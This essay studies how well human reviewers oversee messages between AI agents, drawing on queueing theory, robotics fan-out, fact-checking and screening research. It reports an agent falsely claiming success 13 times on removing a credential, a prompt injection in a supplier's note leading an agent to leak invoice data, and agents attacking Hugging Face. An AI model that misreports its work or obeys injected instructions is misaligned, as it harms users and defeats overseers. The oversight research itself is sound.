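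In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers handed agents more of their reviewing than of any other kind of supervision, and read the work themselves after several rounds of AI review. One explained that "agents and humans catch different types of errors." Anthropic's trial casts some doubt on this, because the testers caught very little that the classifier had missed, though they weren't working on their own projects. Some developers kept part of the supervision to keep understanding their own work, and that understanding could help them notice what a model misses.

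### Blame without control

One attraction of a human router is that everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. But if the charity's router had 14 seconds to review the heat-pump message and no access to the council table, blaming them for the wrong headline would be unfair, and it wouldn't stop the next person in the job from making the same mistake.

Something like this happened to the doctors at Cigna. A medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in a single month signed a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The press later named the medical director, but others had designed the system, and if the former employees are right, it never showed the director the patient's file.

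A nominal reviewer may also make other people less careful. If the charity's manager believes a person checks every message, improving the research agent or adding an automated check may seem less urgent. This is a conjecture, but something similar happened in the teams that wrote the sepsis program, where some agents noticed a problem and left it to somebody else.

The Cigna case supports the argument that naming a reviewer still creates a record and a duty. The company counted each doctor's PXDX denials every month, which let journalists report how many claims each one had rejected. The plans and California law required a doctor's judgement, so patients could sue over not getting it. If the rules had let software decide alone, the judge would have had no basis for objecting to pushing a button. The patients sued the company, not the individual doctors.

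But the record came too late to prevent the denials, and a list of signatures shows only who approved something and when. To judge a router fairly, the charity would also need to know what evidence they could see, how long the message was open and how many others were waiting. It would be reasonable to ask a router why 34 percent went through if they had two minutes and the table row beside the figure, but if 2,000 messages arrived that day, the question should go to whoever set the workload.

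Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility in advance to roles such as the owner of a system or the person with authority to approve. They point out that harm sometimes results from many actions that were each reasonable, so an investigation may never find one decisive mistake. The charity could make its router answerable for the messages they had the time and evidence to check, and its manager for the number of agents. The router would then need permission to let messages wait when there were too many to examine.

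## What human routing costs in time and output

When a message waits for the human router, the agent that needs it may have to wait too. As a company adds agents, the delay grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because messages arrive unevenly and a busy router has little spare time to catch up.

### How long a message waits

Suppose each of the charity's agents sends six messages an hour, and the router takes 45 seconds on average to read one. If messages arrive at a rate *λ* and the average reading time is *s*, the router is busy for a share *ρ* = *λs* of the day. Ten agents send 60 messages an hour, or one a minute, so the router is busy 75 percent of the time.

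Let *W* be the average time from a message's arrival to its release. A new message has to wait for the messages that are already with the router, and then takes *s* itself. The average number already there equals the arrival rate times the average stay, *λW*, and each of them takes *s* on average. Therefore

*W* = *s* + *λWs* = *s* + *ρW*, which gives *W* = *s*/(1 − *ρ*).

With ten agents, that is 45/0.25 = 180 seconds.

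| Agents | Messages an hour | Share of time the router is busy | Average time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 37.5% | 1.2 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 72 | 90% | 7.5 minutes |
| 13 | 78 | 97.5% | 30 minutes |
| 14 | 84 | 105% | Grows without limit |

Fourteen agents produce 63 minutes of reading every hour, so the router falls further behind all the time.

The formula assumes that messages arrive at random, that one router reads them in order, and that reading times vary a lot, with many short messages and a few very long ones. If every message took exactly 45 seconds, the average would fall to about 1.9 minutes with ten agents and 15 minutes with 13. Bursts of messages, such as nine replies to one question, would raise it. The 30 minutes is a long-run average, and a router who started each morning with an empty inbox would usually do better within one working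 day.

In practice, agents waiting for answers would send fewer new messages, so the agents would sit idle and the inbox wouldn't grow forever. The router can release at most 80 messages an hour, however many agents the charity runs. For a job that needs 20 messages in sequence, routing adds a total of one hour with ten agents and ten hours with 13 agents.

A second router who shared the inbox would cut the average delay for 13 agents from 30 minutes to about one. But each router would be idle about half the time, and neither would read every message, so the charity would no longer have one person who could follow the whole job.

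Nights are harder to cover. If ten agents kept up their pace for the 16 hours after the router went home, they would leave 960 messages, which would take 12 hours to read. More likely, most of them would stop at their first question and wait until morning.

*Optimal Information Transmission in Organizations* models congestion in whole networks. When problems arrive slowly, the best layout is a star, with one party at the centre. When they arrive fast, the best layout spreads the work evenly. Under one further assumption, no layout in between is ever the best. This fits the charity's queue, where the human router is a minor delay for ten agents and a serious obstacle for 13. But the model covers only congestion, so it leaves out the benefit of a hub that catches mistakes.

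### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a simpler formula for the number of robots one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The 1 stands for the robot the person is currently dealing with.

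If one of the charity's agents sends a message every ten minutes and the router spends 45 seconds on it, the router can ignore that agent for the other 555 seconds. The fan-out is 555/45 + 1, or about 13, the same limit as in the queue. Messages from 13 agents already wait half an hour, so fan-out is an upper limit on agents per router and a poor guide to staffing. Crandall and colleagues also assume that no robot's performance depends on another's, which doesn't hold for cooperating agents because one held message can stop several of them.

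Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested how much waiting reduces the number of drones one person can supervise. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds for their turn, 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed they needed help.

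When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to interaction time in the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the software version. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A router has one advantage over these operators, because a message that needs attention is visible in the inbox. But an agent that goes wrong without writing to anyone is easy to overlook, just as the drones were. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the charity's router should serve nine agents, and their messages would take 2.3 minutes on average.

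More capable robots need less help, so one person can run more of them. In the maze experiments in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people had 18 simulated robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots planned a way around. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for robots that planned rose to 9.1. A human router gains much less from better agents, because every message must go through the router, including those from agents that don't need help.

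*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots people manage, because the number depends on how long a person trusts a robot to work alone, as well as on how long it really can.

One person has supervised far more machines than these figures suggest. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises at US Army training sites in which a single commander ran missions with a swarm of ground robots and drones. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander's workload was normal in 95 percent of estimates, and the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander directed the swarm and didn't relay messages between robots. Someone directing AI agents in the same way might manage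 100 of them, but could not if they had to read everything the agents wrote.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than 70,000 messages and files on their board in about five days, or roughly 580 an hour. At 45 seconds each, an hour's worth would take 7.3 hours to read, so seven people reading without pause could nearly have kept up. To cover nights and weekends with people who work 40 hours a week, a company would need about 31 readers.

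That is a lot of people for one test, but a large AI company could afford them. Reading the whole board would take 875 hours and cost $35,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to work out what the agents had been doing.

Understanding the messages would have taken much longer than 45 seconds each. At five minutes each, the company would have needed 49 people on duty at all times, and each would have read about a fiftieth of the conversation. To notice a plan spread over many messages, they would have had to keep each other informed, and there are 1,176 possible pairs among 49 people.

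### Hubs in groups of people

Psychologists began comparing hubs with other layouts in groups of people in the 1940s. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) describes experiments that grew out of Alex Bavelas's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five students sat around a table with partitions between them. Each had a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it by passing written notes through slots. Leavitt opened and closed slots to create four layouts. In the "wheel", every note went to or from one central student, while in the "circle" each student could write to two neighbours. The other two were a chain and a Y. Five groups tried each layout, and each group solved 15 problems.

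In any layout, a group of *n* people needs at least 2(*n* − 1) notes for this task. With five people, four notes bring the information together in one place, and four more send out the answer. Leavitt calculated that a group can finish in fewer steps only by sending more notes. One layout needed eight notes and five steps, while another could finish in three steps with 11 notes. A company that pays a person to read every message has a strong reason to prefer fewer messages, even if the job takes longer.

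The wheel groups sent few notes and were well organised. The circle groups sent many, had no leader and worked erratically, but their members enjoyed the task more. In every layout the people in central positions were the most satisfied. But they also solved the puzzle, and someone who only forwards notes might enjoy the role less.

Later experiments, many by the psychologist Marvin Shaw, found that hubs were generally faster on simple problems and open layouts on complex ones. Shaw attributed this to saturation, meaning that the person at the centre had more information and demands than they could handle. The queue gives the same result, since harder messages take longer to read. If the charity's router needed 90 seconds for each message instead of 45, the limit would fall from 13 agents to six.

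Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, studied the same kind of group and criticised the early results. According to a summary by the political scientist David Lazer, quoted in Zenpundit's *Speaking of Utilizing “Tribal” Forms*, they argued that groups in which everyone could write to everyone sometimes beat the hubs, and had done worse mainly because they used their channels badly. AI agents seem to be similar. The first team of agents to write a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of its work until it got a better shared workspace. A company could therefore try organising its agents' direct channels before concluding that it needs a hub.

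Slower communication may sometimes help. *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* reports an online data science competition in which teams with less efficient networks did better on a complex problem. A common explanation is that people try more of their own ideas when it takes longer to hear about each other's. A slow human router might have the same benefit. But a hub is quite an efficient network, because any two members are only two steps apart, so the experiment supports delay more than it supports hubs.

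### When seconds count

Some decisions can't wait for a person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, these systems communicate directly to determine which aircraft should climb and which should descend.

The air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Russian airliner's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's system issued an instruction to climb, and the cargo plane's system issued one to descend. The cargo crew followed their system and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, and all 71 people on board died.

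The controller didn't know what the two systems had agreed and had no time to find out, because 43 seconds is less than the charity's router needs for an average message. After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it.

The accident shows the danger of having both a human hub and a direct channel without a rule for which takes priority. It is not an argument against human hubs in general, since controllers keep aircraft apart safely every day, usually with minutes to spare. A strict human router avoids contradictions by closing the direct channel, but it would be too slow in an emergency like this one. The charity's web page can wait, but agents that defend a computer network during an attack or control machinery may have only seconds to act. Selective routing keeps both the hub and the direct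 channel, so it needs a priority rule.

### Output with fewer interruptions

Software companies have begun to measure how much time and output they lose to human approval, though nearly all the figures concern people who approve an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that business customers who let a classifier approve commands in Claude Code ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. These customers chose this mode, so they may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about agents. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

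*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The gain in output is much smaller. The two figures cover different groups of users, but two likely reasons for the gap are that developers did other work while an agent waited for them and that they still had to read the finished code.

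By the fan-out formula, one person could run almost nine times as many agents if the neglect time were nine times as long. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that running three or four sessions at once is normal. Zhou's team benefits more at night. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. With a human router, a team of agents could work overnight only if someone worked the night shift or the agents had no messages to send each other.

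These users still slow down for some work. Zhou checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies every step by hand when Claude is working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let it send messages to other people without approval. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product and presumably chose satisfied customers, but even so, all three have a person check the actions that are hardest to undo.

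### How much review a reliability target requires

A company that doesn't want people to check everything needs to know how much they do have to check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a person. The reliability of the system and the person together is

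*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure *h* but assumed it was 90 percent. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of the first half correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's wrong answers were better flagged as uncertain. About 84 percent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

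If the charity's router had to read only those shares of the messages, the limit of 13 agents would rise to 34 with GPT-5.4 and 45 with Sonnet 5. This is only an illustration, because a message between agents isn't a medical question with a known answer. The saving also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels of confidence, and no threshold worked except sending every case to a person.

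The amount of review rises steeply with the target. At 85 percent, every system needed a person for more than 90 percent of cases. This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it is not strong support for checking everything. Chatrath and colleagues added a five-point safety margin when they chose the thresholds, which raised the 85 percent target to 90 percent, the same accuracy they assumed for the person working alone. A more accurate reviewer would have allowed more automation. At the lower target, the result depends less on the reviewer, and Sonnet 5's threshold would still have been good enough with people who were right only 68 percent of the time.

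### What unread messages cost

Leaving messages unread also has drawbacks, mainly wasted work and repairs. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the first error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through. The failure typically became visible after another 67 percent of the run, so a reviewer who stopped the error early could have saved about two-thirds of the work. An AI model did the classification, and the study left out runs in which agents recovered from their errors.

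Repairing the damage often takes more than restoring an earlier version. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

A router's delays can also cause mistakes that need repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which leading models duplicated a change to stored data in 56 to 74 percent of cases when the first request was still in progress or had arrived twice. An agent that hears nothing for half an hour may send its request again, and a router who releases both copies could cause a double payment.

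In *Getting Out of the Loop*, David Proctor describes losing both time and output to human routing. For about a year, Proctor personally reviewed and approved every meaningful action by a growing group of agents, and became the bottleneck. Proctor then let the agents work more independently and recorded their actions with a commercial tool that the article promotes.

Within a month, an agent that was supposed to remove a live password-like credential from a file had reported success 13 times in a row without removing it. The credential stayed exposed for five days. Another agent switched the version of some files that Proctor was editing, which took about an hour to fix.

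A human router might not have prevented either problem. Someone reading only the messages would have seen 13 reports that all was well, and the second agent caused its problem without sending a message. To fix these problems, Proctor chose to make agents read the changed file before reporting success and to give each agent its own working copy.

At $40 an hour, 45 seconds of a router's time costs 50 cents. Suppose one message in 50 contains a serious mistake. A router who catches 13.6 percent of these mistakes, like Anthropic's testers, has to read about 368 messages to stop one, at a cost of $184. A router who catches 39 percent, like the programmers with silent defects, has to read about 128, at a cost of $64. By this rough calculation, reading every message pays for itself if the average serious mistake would cost more than $184 in the first case or $64 in the second.

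Those figures leave out false alarms and the time agents spend waiting, so the actual cost is higher. If a resident points out the wrong heat-pump figure on the first morning, the charity can correct its page for much less than $184. But if the council has already used the figure to plan its electricity grid, or an agent has published the list of donors, the router would have cost less than the damage.

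## What makes a human reviewer more reliable

The more mistakes a router catches, the less it costs to stop each one. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers, but mostly with people who check a single agent's work or inspect other things, such as luggage.

### A clearer display

A reviewer might find more errors if an agent's trace, the record of its plans, actions and sources, were easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program for supervising an agent that browses the web.

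In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at once, and nine of the 12 complained that the traces were long or repetitive. Participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

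The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the explanation and 65 percent with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process of the charity's research agent would look reasonable too, since it opened the right table before misreading it.

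For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

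With so few people, all these figures are rough. One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the trace.

### Evidence the agent didn't write

Zhu and Cai argue that a check should compare what actually happened with what the user wanted, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a display built on this principle. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so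 nothing in the request looks wrong.

Their program records the agent's actions directly and does not use the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file, the program lists everything that went into it, including the sources of its sources. It can then show the reviewer that the attachment contains material from the raw rows, with links to the recorded steps.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

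| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from linking them is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate this gain at 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the linked statement. A router would also see far fewer unsafe messages than these volunteers did, so they would have less reason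 to stay alert.

Software can use the same evidence without a person. In a separate test, the program detected 89 percent of violations. When it could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But when parts of the record were missing and the program blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77 percent of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

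Agents also make choices they never mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find such choices and point to evidence that a user can check. A monitor that can do this might show the charity's router that the research agent used an old table because it couldn't open the new one.

### Skills that fade

Reviewers need to stay skilled enough to judge the evidence they are given. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so they get less practice in the skills they need when the agent fails. Newcomers may never learn those skills.

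Training could worsen the effects of reviewer fatigue. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers who approve quickly will reward agents for writing confident messages that are easy to skim, and reviewers will then approve those messages even faster.

Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from older kinds of automation, from people who use chatbots to study or write, and from users' own accounts. It doesn't show how quickly someone who oversees agents every day would lose skill. Practice can also make reviewers better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments in which people working without help were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later one, after the same pool of people had gained experience. They looked up the facts themselves, which a router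 who only approves messages would not do.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make reviewers pause and think, such as by asking what evidence would change their minds, and to group related actions so reviewers can judge them together. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. Employers could also watch for warning signs such as shorter reviews, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop being useful once people work towards it.

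The paper is an argument and doesn't test these measures. Other researchers have tested two of them, having reviewers judge first and planting errors. Two more are new proposals: tracking whether reviewers still ask for information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's style changes as the reviewers tire. This lack of testing is common. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks.

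### Judging first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little. Recording their own view beforehand should prevent this, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which doing so reduced over-reliance on AI. All the teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues judged first, so we can't tell from that experiment how much judging first protected them. The experts were reluctant to change a rating even when the AI's score was sound, which suggests that people who judge first may also ignore good advice.

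The main drawback is the work involved, because a router who researched every figure before opening the message would be doing the research agent's job. It takes less work to read the question and write down a plausible range first. Someone who expects "under 10 percent" will stop to question a figure of 34 percent, but not one of 4.3 percent. This adaptation is untested and works only for messages whose content the router can roughly predict.

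### AI help for the reviewer

An AI assistant can find evidence much faster than a person, but the person may just adopt its conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human reviewer.

Jain and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their AI searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those 280, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences.

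People who saw only the AI's search results and quotations were more accurate than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3 percent against 71.3 percent). When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0 and 61.5 percent). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84 and 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. Of the forms of help tested, only the evidence without a verdict clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent.

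Once the pool of reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Employers would need to retest an assistant as their reviewers improve.

The best overall result, 91.3 percent accuracy, came from having the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and several people with access to the evidence vote on the other 15 percent. This supports sending people only the sentences the AI is unsure about, rather than having a person judge everything.

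AI assistants that cite sources have also helped people review court papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt cases in which a creditor wanted an uncontested ruling. An assistant that cited passages in the files raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. With its help, they made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance the lender had written off. Much of this work is finding a fact in a document, as the charity's router would do with the council table.

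### Planted errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, appearing in 2 percent of images rather than 50 percent, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. International rules also require screeners to keep training, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

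Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with students searching for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, they added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary images and, after each planted target, told students where it had been. Students found 75.6 percent of the real targets, up from 68.0 percent, without a significant rise in false alarms.

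The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students who got planted examples of only one letter became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked earlier at letters resembling the target they had seen planted most often, rather than inspecting more letters. If the charity planted only wrong numbers, its router might get better at spotting those and still miss an instruction copied from a malicious web page.

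Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier research, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing searchers the areas they hadn't looked at. Disabling a button for ten seconds may therefore do little to help a human router.

Planted errors also measure attention more directly than sensors do. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measurements couldn't distinguish programmers who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it, and that eye movements were an unreliable indicator. The programmers who fixed the defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for the others, so an employer who judged routers by how often they clicked might penalise the careful ones.

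### A second checker

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it. The nurses may each check it independently, or the second may mainly confirm the first nurse's work, which is called a "primed" check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a completed form doesn't show which kind of check took place.

The measured benefit of double-checking is small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 drugs to prevent one error. A systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies hadn't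 established whether the checks were independent.

Staff may also skip much of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted mistakes, the typical participant completed one of the seven steps of a double-check. Only 55 percent noticed that the drug, its strength or its form was wrong.

Separate judgements helped more in the fact-checking experiments. The majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual reviewers. But each sentence needed an average of 5.5 reviewers, so the charity should save independent checks for work it can't easily take back.

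### A specification for the charity's router

The charity could combine these results in the following procedure. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and its numbers are starting points.

1. The research agent sends each figure with its source and intended use. Software opens the source itself, copies the relevant row and returns the message to the agent if the numbers differ.
2. The router reads the question and writes down a plausible range before seeing the answer.
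3. The router then sees the message, the source row, the charity's original instructions and what the next agent will do with the information. The display marks missing evidence as missing and shows no AI verdict.
4. The router passes the message on, edits it, adds a remark, returns it or blocks it. Software delivers exactly the approved text and holds anything the router hasn't answered. The router can also pause an agent or withdraw its access to tools.
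5. Before the page goes online, a second person checks it against the sources without seeing the router's decisions.

The router should know the subject and have no stake in the page's deadline. They should also research some figures without AI every week to stay in practice.

The router would handle at most 50 messages a day, 40 real and ten planted. Anthropic's testers had become much less reliable by their 50th prompt, so this is a cautious limit for a whole day. It leaves more than nine minutes for each message, close to the time programmers spent on tasks where they fixed a silent defect. Three agents could each send about 13 messages a day. If the agents needed to send more, the charity would have to hire another router or let some messages through unread.

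The planted errors should be ones the software can't catch, such as a correct figure from the wrong year, a figure for another town, a missing qualification or an instruction copied from a web page. If the router passes one, the software stops it before delivery and shows the router what was wrong. The charity should also count how many correct messages the router delays, and compare the planted errors with real ones found later, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

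In a month of 20 working days, the router would see 200 planted errors. If they caught half, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, or 14 for each of four equally common kinds of error. A reasonable target is 56 percent, the rate that would halve the number of failed jobs in the earlier example with ten agents. If the router falls short, the charity should first reduce the number of messages and improve the evidence. If the rate is still too low, the charity should stop counting the router as a safeguard and rely instead on limits to what the agents can do and an independent check of the finished page.
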